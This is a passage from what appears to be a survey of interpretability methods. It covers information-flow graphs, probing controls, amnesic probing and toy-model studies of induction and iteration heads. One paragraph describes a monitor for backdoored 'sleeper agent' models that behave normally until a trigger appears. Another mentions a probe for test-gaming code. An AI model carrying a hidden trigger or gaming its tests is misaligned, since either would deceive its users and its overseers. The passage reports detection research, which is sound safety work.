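Ferrando and Voita used Information Flow Routes to draw graphs for indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, and counted how often each head had an edge in them. A batch of 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. Most of the frequent heads belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by patching, but several heads outside it appeared in nearly every graph. These heads also contributed to control prompts that used three different names instead of repeating one, and they disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the control frequencies. *The Same But Different* (2024), which applied Information Flow Routes and patching to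 models of several languages, also found that the former tends to pick out more generic components and larger circuits.

A second comparison used the greater-than task, in which a model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Earlier patching experiments had used prompts with start years ending in 01 as the contrast, and for these Ferrando and Voita's graphs contained the same heads as for the original prompts. With start years ending in 00, the heads known from patching became less important. Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on the choice of template.

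The two findings are compatible. A head can take part in both prompts while carrying a different number in each. Patching detects that change, whereas the frequency only reflects whether the head takes part. Subtracting the frequencies also requires a contrast, and the result again depended on whether 01 or 00 was used.

The method is most useful on ordinary text, where matched prompts are hard to write. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Ferrando and Voita found that heads reading mainly from the previous token were among the most important in their layers across 1,000 sentences of web text. The heads that contributed most to addition problems were among the least important on web text. Some heads that were active mainly on computer code had OV circuits that promoted tokens such as "iOS" and "Xcode", which is separate evidence about what they write. Ferrando and Voita did not ablate any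 of these heads, so the evidence for their specialised roles is correlational.

Two properties limit what these graphs can show about a component's function. First, the graph's weights do not depend on which word the researcher wants to explain. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traced the method's credit back to the input tokens on prompts with three different names. The third name received 7.2% of the credit whether they asked about that name or another one. Second, the method takes attention weights as given. An S-inhibition head can appear in the graph because it writes a large vector at the final position, but the graph cannot show that this vector affects where the name movers attend.

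### Dividing credit with UNPACK

Chen and colleagues developed UNPACK to trace these missing connections, also from a single run. It relies on the fact that attention heads and MLP blocks both compute $\phi(S)\,U$, a weighted sum of the vectors $U$, where the scores $S$ determine the weights.

| | Attention head | MLP block |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | positions it reads from | neurons |
| Scores $S$ | comparisons of query and key | inputs to the neurons |
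| Selections $\phi(S)$ | attention weights | activations of the neurons |
| Values $U$ | what it would write from each position | the vector each neuron adds |

UNPACK holds the selections at the values they had during the run. Each component's credit starts as its direct logit attribution, either for one token or for the difference between two. The algorithm then passes this credit backwards in two stages.

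The first stage divides a component's credit $I$ among its entries:

$$I_i = I \cdot \frac{\phi(S)_i\,\langle U_i, d\rangle}{\sum_k \phi(S)_k\,\langle U_k, d\rangle}$$

At the output, $d$ is the direction of the answer. At earlier layers, it is the vector that the layer's heads or MLP block wrote. An entry that points against $d$ gets negative credit.

The division becomes unstable when entries nearly cancel. If two entries contribute +5 and −4, the formula turns one unit of credit into +5 and −4 units, and repeating this over many layers would inflate the credit without limit. UNPACK therefore keeps the size of the denominator at or above a floor of 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions. In this example, the floor raises the denominator from 1 to 7.2, so the two entries receive +0.69 and −0.56 units, and only 0.14 of the original unit continues backwards. Chen and colleagues tested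 how well the resulting ranking of input tokens predicted the effect of deleting them. The ranking did no better than chance without the floor, but its predictions were reliable with any multiplier of 0.2 or more.

The second stage passes each entry's credit to the earlier components that produced it. For a neuron, these are the components that wrote its input. An attention head has three branches:

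- The query branch goes to components that wrote at the position where the head acts, according to their share in the query side of the score.
- The key branch goes to components that wrote at the position the head reads from, according to their share in the key side.
- The value branch goes to components that wrote at that same position, according to their share in what the head reads there.

Each branch receives a third of the credit. This even split is a convention, so UNPACK can rank the contributors within a branch but does not measure whether queries matter more than values for a given head.

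Chen and colleagues first checked the edge weights against ablation in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For an edge into an attention head, the weight is the spread of a component's contributions to the attention scores across positions, since adding the same amount to every score would not change the attention. They summed these weights over all later heads, then removed the component's vector from the input of every later attention layer and measured how much worse the model predicted held-out text. They did the same for MLP blocks. Within each layer, the rank correlation between the summed weight and the drop in prediction quality averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP blocks, depending on the model.

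These correlations are high, but each within-layer correlation is based on only five components, which Chen and colleagues chose to cover the range of weights. Components with similar weights would be harder to rank. The check also does not test the two-stage division of credit, because the edge weights do not use it.

Chen and colleagues tested the division on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They started the backward pass from a head with a known role and ranked the earlier heads by their credit in each branch. The table gives the median rank, over 100 prompts, of the highest-ranked head with the expected role.

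| Connection | Branch | Rank without layer-0 heads | Rank with layer-0 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition to name mover | query | 1 | 3 |
| S-inhibition to name mover | key | 10 | 21 |
| Duplicate-token to S-inhibition | value | 1 | 1 |
| Induction to S-inhibition | value | 2 | 5 |
| Previous-token to induction | key | 3 | 7 |

Wang and colleagues had claimed all of these connections except the second. UNPACK recovered the claimed connections near the top of the right branch, and each appeared in at least 95% of the cases. The first two rows are the best evidence that the branches carry information, because the same S-inhibition heads rank first as an influence on the name movers' queries but only tenth for their keys.

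### Credit and causal effect

Some of these ranks worsen when layer-0 heads are included in the comparison, because those heads receive a lot of credit. Chen and colleagues tested whether this credit was related to the task by repeating the analysis on matched control prompts with three different names. The table shows the average share of credit that some heads received as inputs to later heads in the circuit.

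| Head | Role in the circuit | Feeds | Indirect-object prompts | Control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | S-inhibition heads | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| 5.5 | induction | S-inhibition heads | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| 4.11 | previous-token | induction heads | 2.92% | 0.46% |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | name movers | 1.46% | 0.60% |
| 0.11 | none | S-inhibition heads | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| 0.1 | duplicate-token | S-inhibition heads | 10.82% | 14.65% |

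On the indirect-object prompts alone, heads 0.11 and 0.1 look far more important than any other head. On the control prompts, which have no repeated name to detect, these two heads receive about as much credit or more, while the first four heads lose 59% to 95% of their share. Chen and colleagues compare the layer-0 heads to a bias term, which adds the same value whatever the input.

The way UNPACK divides credit may favour such components. After the first step, it traces what a layer wrote without regard to the direction of the answer, so credit goes to whichever components wrote a lot. A component that raises a head's score equally for every position also gets a share of the query credit, although it doesn't change the attention weights. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, which also works from a single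 run but avoids the second problem. For each position that a head attends to, ACC++ removes contributions to the score one by one, recalculating the attention weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become the edges of the graph. These edges explain the attention but not necessarily the answer, and ACC++ does not trace back through MLP blocks.

The control prompts distinguish credit that appears with the task from credit that is always present. They do not measure causal effect, since a model can also depend on a constant contribution. For example, head 0.1 belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by patching, but a researcher who kept only heads that lose credit on the controls would discard it. The head's share of the credit can stay high while the content it writes changes.

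In reward models, which score the answers of other models, a component's direct contribution to the reward can differ greatly from the effect of patching it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analyzing such models, compares the two measures. In one comparison on the Skywork model, the MLP block of the last layer contributed most to the reward, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the MLP block of the first layer had the largest effect, although its direct contribution was unremarkable. Across all 64 components, the average rank correlation between the two measures for Skywork was −0.26. Part of this gap is expected, because direct contributions leave out effects that pass through later layers, and because the comparison used only one pair of answers for each quality that the reward measures.

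A single-run graph is convenient because it works on any prompt, and requiring a control also removes some of that convenience. Chen and colleagues had no suitable control for the greater-than task, so they could not tell whether the credit given to layer-0 components was specific to the task. The components named in the patching circuit ranked within the top four with layer 0 excluded, and mostly around tenth with it included.

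In *Attention as a Routing Graph*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) built a simple graph by ranking edges by attention weight times the length of the value vector. They kept the 15 strongest edges into the answer position, then repeated this from the positions those edges came from, for four steps in all. To test the graph, they cut its edges in GPT-2 small. This lowered the logit of the correct token by 4.42 on repeated sequences, compared with 0.09 when they cut the same number of random edges. On the indirect-object task, the logit difference fell by 5.30, compared with 0.13 for random edges.

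The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from these numbers. Manvi and Tajreen selected edges partly for their high attention weights, whereas a random edge usually carries very little attention, so cutting it changes almost nothing. They acknowledge that this difference accounts for part of the gap and that they did not measure how much. Random edges with the same total attention would be a fairer control. The graphs also almost always included several known previous-token and induction heads but only sometimes included later heads of the circuits, so a large effect from cutting a graph's edges does not mean that the graph is complete.

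### Comparing two graphs

Researchers also compare graphs, for instance to see whether two models do a task in the same way. Sheng and Fu (2026) show in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that the answer can depend on details of the comparison that papers often omit. They obtained their circuits by training masks and by pruning, but the same difficulties arise with graphs from a single run.

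Sheng and Fu used two eight-layer transformers that predicted the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. All weights were free in one model, and 75% were fixed at zero in the other. Sheng and Fu ranked the 1,024 heads of each model by how many of the circuit's connections ran through them, then compared the two top-ten lists. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was 0.666 on proofs that both models solved, which corresponds to eight shared heads out of ten, and 0.554 on near misses.

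However, many heads had the same number of connections, and the ranking placed tied heads in the order the program listed them. If 50 heads tie for the last places in both models, this rule puts the same heads in both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random without changing the circuits, the overlap fell to 0.028 and 0.027, or about one shared head in every two comparisons. Ranking heads by Ferrando and Voita's frequencies could cause the same problem, since several heads appear in nearly every graph.

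The overlap between connections was low from the start. Sheng and Fu grouped connections by properties such as their layer and the types of component they join, and compared the ten highest-scoring groups. The overlap was 0.163 on solved proofs and 0.142 on near misses, only slightly higher than the 0.155 and 0.137 from random draws that favoured high-scoring groups. A high overlap also needs to be compared with chance. When they extracted a circuit twice from each of two models, the overlap was about 0.8 in both. Chance would have given about 0.6 in the model with all its weights and more than 0.75 in the sparse one, so an overlap of 0.8 is much weaker evidence of repeatability in the sparse model.

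Sheng and Fu also tested single heads by ablation. They had used the number of connections to select ten heads for each of nine tasks. Of these 90 selections, 31 in the full model and 46 in the sparse one were among the 100 heads with the largest effects, compared with about 9 expected by chance. The number of connections therefore helps predict causal effect, but many of the selected heads have only a small effect on their own. Sheng and Fu recommend that papers state how they extracted a circuit, which threshold they used, how they broke ties, what the random baseline was, and whether they compared heads or connections.

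Two circuits may work in the same way even if their edges still overlap little after these checks. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for copying a sequence, with tokens that ranged from rare to common. The circuits for different frequencies had different edges, but edges that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped copy tokens in the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most frequency ranges were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same procedure did detect a difference in small transformers that they trained to follow two separate rules.

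Conversely, two circuits can share a head that uses different information in each. Franco and colleagues traced GPT-2 small on indirect-object prompts in which the right name came either first or second in the opening clause. The graphs fell into two clear groups by name order. Name mover 9.9 appeared in both, so a comparison that counted only shared heads would have recorded it as a match. But the contributions that steered its attention differed so much between the groups that their summary vectors pointed in partly opposite directions. Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe these contributions, and it labelled one, found only when the right name came second, as marking the second item of a pair. They regard such descriptions as suggestive.

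## Training probes on component activations

An information-flow graph shows that one component's output reaches another, but reveals little about what that output contains. Researchers test for specific content, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement, by training a probe to detect it in the output while keeping the model's weights fixed. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the content is decodable, which is the second rung of Huang's ladder.

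### Fitting one probe per component

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a property and collect texts labelled with it.
2. Run the model on each text and store the activation of every component of interest at a fixed position, often the last token.
3. Train a separate classifier for each component on some of the texts.
4. Measure each classifier's accuracy on the remaining texts.
5. Rank the components by this accuracy.

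For a yes-or-no property, the usual choice is a logistic probe. It takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the loss over $N$ labelled examples:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

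The last term is optional and keeps the weights small. With $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the activation $(1, 0.5)$ gives $w \cdot x = 1.5$ and a probability of 0.82. The vector $w$ also gives the direction in activation space along which the probability rises fastest. For a property with several values, the probe has a weight vector for each value and a softmax in place of $\sigma$.

The residual stream after a layer combines the outputs of all earlier components, so a successful probe there doesn't show which component supplied the information. A successful probe on a single attention head's output shows that this head's output carries the information, although the head may only have copied it from elsewhere.

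Li, Patel and colleagues used this procedure in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) to look for heads related to truthfulness in LLaMA-7B. They paired the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with true and false answers to get 5,918 labelled pairs. For each pair, they ran the model on the question followed by the answer and stored every head's output at the last token. They trained one probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and validated it on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy.

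Li and colleagues trained each probe to classify labeled question–answer pairs as true or false, then ranked the heads by their probes' validation accuracy. This differs from the survey's description of probing, which suggests that the probes themselves sort heads by function.

TruthfulQA averages 4.1 false answers and 3.2 true ones per question, so a probe that labeled every answer false would be right about 56% of the time. That is a fairer baseline than the 50% Li and colleagues used. Picking the best of many probes also inflates the top score. With about 1,180 validation pairs, the best of 1,024 uninformative probes would beat chance by roughly 5 percentage points through luck, far too little to explain the top score of 83.3%.

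The ranking does not show that the information is confined to the top heads. A probe trained on the outputs of all heads together reached only 84.4%, so the best head alone held nearly everything that this probe could use. Within that head, a second probe restricted to directions at right angles to the first probe's still beat chance. Li and colleagues also found that probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, and suggest that the model has information that does not appear in its answers. The two figures are hard to compare because the probe chooses between two labels, while the model writes an answer.

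### Controls for a high accuracy

A probe can reach high accuracy for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned or uses. Researchers have a control for each of the main reasons.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Simple baseline, such as the commonest label or the text's length | The property is predictable without the activations |
| Control task with random labels | The probe memorised the labels |
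| Untrained network | The input alone makes the property decodable |
| Held-out format | The probe detects the layout or source of the texts |
| Removal of the decoded information | The output does not depend on the information |

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the second control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows their results, in percent, for ELMo, a 2018 language model based on a recurrent network.

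| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted capacity | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, restricted capacity | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so the extra capacity mostly helped the probe memorise. Selectivity improved reliably with smaller hidden layers and, for tagging, with fewer training examples, but not with dropout, which was then the most popular way to constrain probes.

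Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble natural language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the probe's best strategy is to memorise the tags. The activations also affect the control accuracy, because a probe can memorise a word's tag only if it can identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that elicits the property through a prompt. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

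The random labels also have to preserve the pattern behind any shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between state and label. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one.

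Probing an untrained network shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the input. Hewitt and Liang put a recurrent network with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe on this network identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first trained layer. They used a slightly different probe to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, and it reached 79.9% on the random network and 89.7% on the trained layer. Most of the part-of-speech accuracy was therefore available from the words themselves, while the trained layer made a larger difference for sentence structure.

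None of these controls detects a label that coincides with the format of the text. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) built such a case using 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which represented deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A linear probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark also scored 100%, because the two sets of labels were the same. When they used regression to remove the source, the number of answer options and the response length from the activations, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance.

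Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format accounts for the entire separation, but their regression cannot establish this. Because each benchmark stood for one type of reasoning, removing the source makes the average activations of the three types nearly equal, and a linear probe would fall to chance even if the model did represent the type of reasoning. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy is no evidence for such a representation. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need each type of reasoning in several formats, and could then train the probe on some and test it on another.

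### Removing what the probe decodes

A probe that passes these controls still leaves open whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test this by deleting the information and measuring the effect on the model's output. For a yes-or-no property with probe direction $w$, the deletion replaces an activation $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

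If $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, removing the direction of $w$ from $h$ leaves $(0, 4)$, and this probe now gives the same answer for every input. Removing one direction is seldom enough, because a new probe can often find another, as in the truthfulness experiment. Elazar and colleagues therefore alternated between training a probe and removing its directions until a new probe did at most one percentage point better than guessing the most common label.

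They applied the method to the 768-dimensional activations in the final layer of BERT, a language model, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before they removed any directions, BERT was right about 94% of the time, because the word itself was visible in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
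|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing the directions used to decode coarse part of speech damaged word prediction far more than removing random directions, so prediction depended on something in those directions. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not make prediction worse. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because the removal left only 30 dimensions and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

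Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the results for phrase boundaries show that decodable information need not matter for the output. Those results depend on the inputs. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, the model's accuracy was 57.7% before any removal. Removing information about phrase starts lowered it to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.5% and 57.3% after random removal.

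A deletion can remove too much, because a probe may rely on anything that correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels alongside the edited activations and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech, named entities and phrase boundaries, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares two newer methods that delete less. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which runs from the average activation of the other classes to the average activation of that class. For coarse part of speech, that would be 12 directions instead of 264. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property.

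A deletion can also remove too little. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) defines removal as complete when a separate probe, trained only on unedited activations, gives every value of the property the same probability after the deletion. Even then, later layers may rebuild the property from nonlinear traces. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The model may also hold redundant copies of the property, and a pattern can stay fully decodable after a researcher removes the heads that seemed to carry it. A deletion that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the property, as Barez and colleagues also point out.

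### The features behind a truth probe

Researchers sometimes inspect a probe's weights to learn which features of the activation matter. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that a probe weights most heavily are the ones that affect the model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements as "True" or "False" and to answer incorrectly. Their probe was a single direction $w$ at layer 20 that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

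To divide this direction into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of feature directions from a large dictionary. Here the dictionary had 16,384 features. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ its strength on a given input, then

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

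Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. The first used $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe. The second used the average size of the gradient of the logit difference between "True" and "False" with respect to $f_i$, which measures how strongly a small change in the feature would move the answer. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200. This was above the chance level of less than one shared feature in 100, but most of the features in the two lists were different.

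They then subtracted sets of features from the activation and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features, so the probe-only features affected the probe more and the model less.

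The order stayed the same when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, but the gap narrowed, with 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. They also compared several other interventions, using 16 features in each set.

| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% |
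| Shared features | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The first row shows that the probe direction affects the answer. The alignment ranking misses the relevant features because it leaves out $f_i$, so it can include features that point along $w$ but are rarely active. The second row uses a trained selection that accounts for both alignment and activity. This selection shares only 3 of its 16 features with the alignment ranking and has almost three times the effect. The paper's title is therefore broader than its result, which is that a probe's weights alone do not identify the features through which the model uses the information.

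The shared features seem to push the model towards answering "True", whether or not that is correct, so the flips also do not show that these features make the model honest or dishonest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

The main result comes from one probe at one layer of one model, and it depends on how one autoencoder divides up the activation. The autoencoder only approximated the original activation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89. Tiwari and colleagues also tried a probe for code that games its tests, in Qwen3-8B. The autoencoder there preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, and removing features hardly changed the probe's predictions on the original activations. They treat this as a failed precondition and draw no causal conclusion from it.

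They also considered a logistic probe for the truth task, but its most heavily weighted features depended on the penalty $\lambda$. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every setting, but with the strongest penalty, its top 30 features had an overlap of only 0.07 with those of the unpenalised probe (shared features divided by all features on either list). Probes with nearly the same training accuracy can therefore lead to very different conclusions about which features matter.

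### Counting in a vision transformer

Information can also be causally important where a probe hardly finds it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count between 1 and 10 black shapes until it made no errors. A vision transformer processes an image as a grid of patches, with one token for each patch and an additional token, called CLS, that collects information for the final prediction. Because the model is not a language model, the study shows what can happen in a transformer, but not how often it happens in language models.

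One study compared linear probes for object count with activation patching. In one test, an object appeared alone in one image and with a second object in another. The researchers took the state of that object's token from the two-object image and inserted it at the same position in the run on the single-object image.

| Token and layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the prediction? |
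|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | weakly | yes |
| Object, final layers | yes, above 90% | no |
| CLS, middle layers | yes, about 90% | no |
| CLS, final layers | yes | yes |

Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention reads partial count information from the object tokens and is still adding it to CLS, so patching CLS there has little effect on the result. By the final layers, the model no longer passes information from the object tokens to CLS. They describe this account as preliminary. The architecture explains part of the object tokens' late loss of influence, since they cannot pass information to CLS after the last attention step.

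The mismatch in the middle layers arises partly because the probe had to predict the exact count out of ten, whereas patching only had to change the predicted count. Patching could therefore succeed on a token that carried only "more than one object", even though the probe would fail. Consistent with this, patching an object's state from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the prediction to 2 but never to 3.

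*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related mismatch in BAGEL and Janus-Pro, two models that handle both images and text. In text-only tests, removing a single direction derived from the image-generation pathway lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 percentage points more than on logical ones in BAGEL, and by 8.0 points more in Janus-Pro. Probes could also decode spatial information from the image-understanding pathway, but removing the directions that Zhang and colleagues tried there, singly or in groups, caused broad damage rather than selectively affecting spatial tasks, so the information may still matter in a form that the method could not isolate.

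### What probes are good for

Probes take little compute and are useful for finding where information is available. For example, they can show at which layer a property becomes linearly decodable, or whether a model's activations reveal a sensitive attribute of the user. A failed probe is less informative than a successful one, because the property may be present in a nonlinear form or the training set may be too small.

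Monitoring needs only a reliable signal, even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Its direction was the difference between average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. These examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the detector recognised triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. This was a demanding test, because a monitor that relied on the format of its training texts would fail once the format changed. The result may not hold elsewhere, since MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute it to an unusually large difference between triggered and normal activations.

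A probe also gives researchers a direction to test by editing activations. Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of their highest-ranked heads while LLaMA-7B wrote its answers. The model's score for answers that were both true and informative rose from 30.5% to 34.8% when they shifted along the probe's weights, and to 31.2% along a random direction. Shifting along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers raised it to 42.3%. The direction that best separated true from false answers in training was thus not the most effective one for changing the model's answers. If shifting along a probe's weights changes little, it is worth trying the difference in averages before concluding that the head's output has no effect on the behaviour.

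## Studying a simplified model in place of the original

A probe can show that a component's output contains some information, but not how the model computed it. Working out the computation is hard in a large model, where thousands of components contribute at once. Researchers therefore often study a simpler model, or surrogate, and infer from it what the original does. There are three main kinds:

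- A toy transformer is a small model that researchers train from scratch. It shares no weights with the large models they want to understand.
- A simplified proxy is the original model with cruder versions of some of its own parts, such as an attention head whose queries and keys keep only a few dimensions.
- A replacement model is the original with some parts swapped for a separately trained network, which reproduces their output in units that are easier to read.

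Findings from a toy transformer apply to a large model only if the same mechanism does the same job in the large model, while those from a proxy or replacement apply only if it computes its output the same way the original does.

### Induction heads in toy transformers

Elhage and colleagues worked out how induction heads operate in transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. Once the attention weights are fixed, such a model is essentially linear. Elhage and colleagues could therefore multiply out its weight matrices and write the logits as a sum over paths from the input tokens to the output.

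Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. The induction head has to attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", which happens in four steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" and adds information about "Aunt" to the residual stream at "Sally".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its key at "Sally" partly from this information.
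3. The head's query at the second "Aunt" matches that key, so it attends to "Sally".
4. The head's OV circuit raises the logit of "Sally".

The second step is an example of K-composition, in which one head's output enters another head's keys. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $P$ is the OV circuit of the previous-token head, the induction head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ contains the term

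$$e_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, P\, e_{j-1}$$

This term should be large when the token before position $j$ is the same as the token at position $i$.

If this account is right, the matrix in this formula should match each token with itself, and the OV circuit should make each token raise its own logit. Elhage and colleagues tested both predictions with eigenvalues, since a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens promotes itself. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, but the induction heads' eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive for both matrices. This is strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own logits.

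Researchers can misread even a model this small. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in the calculation behind their diagram of how heads compose. The faulty calculation responded strongly to the induction pattern but filtered out other kinds of composition, so the paper understated how much the heads interact.

### From small models to large ones

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* then argues that induction heads matter in models of every size. It proposes that they account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. It measures this improvement as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. Because MLP blocks and extra layers make the weights of large models much harder to analyse, the paper relies on the behavioural definition of induction heads given earlier.

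The evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning comes from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Induction heads form early in training, at the same time as in-context learning improves sharply. If a change to the architecture alters when the heads can form, the improvement shifts to match. In small models, ablating the heads also greatly reduces in-context learning.

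| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The toy result applies to large models only if they contain heads that behave the same way, work by the same mechanism, and do the same job. Elhage and colleagues support the first two points by reporting that large models form many induction heads, again through K-composition with a previous-token head. The third is less certain, because anything else that develops at the same stage of training would also coincide with the improvement, and comparisons discussed later suggest that the heads' role changes with scale.

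### Iteration heads

*Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) uses toy transformers to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate results. In its tasks, the model updates a state $s$ with one input $x$ at a time, by a rule $s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. In the parity task, for example, the state is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 otherwise. Given the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the model should write 1, 1, 0, 1.

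To write each state, the model needs the previous state, which it has just written, and the next input, which it has to find. Cabannes and colleagues worked out how a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer could do this. Suppose the model is about to write the third state in the example. The marker that ends the input is at position 5, and the second state is at position 7.

1. The first-layer head attends to the end marker and retrieves its position, 5.
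2. The first-layer MLP block helps to compute the position of the next input, 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The second-layer head attends to position 3 and reads the third input.
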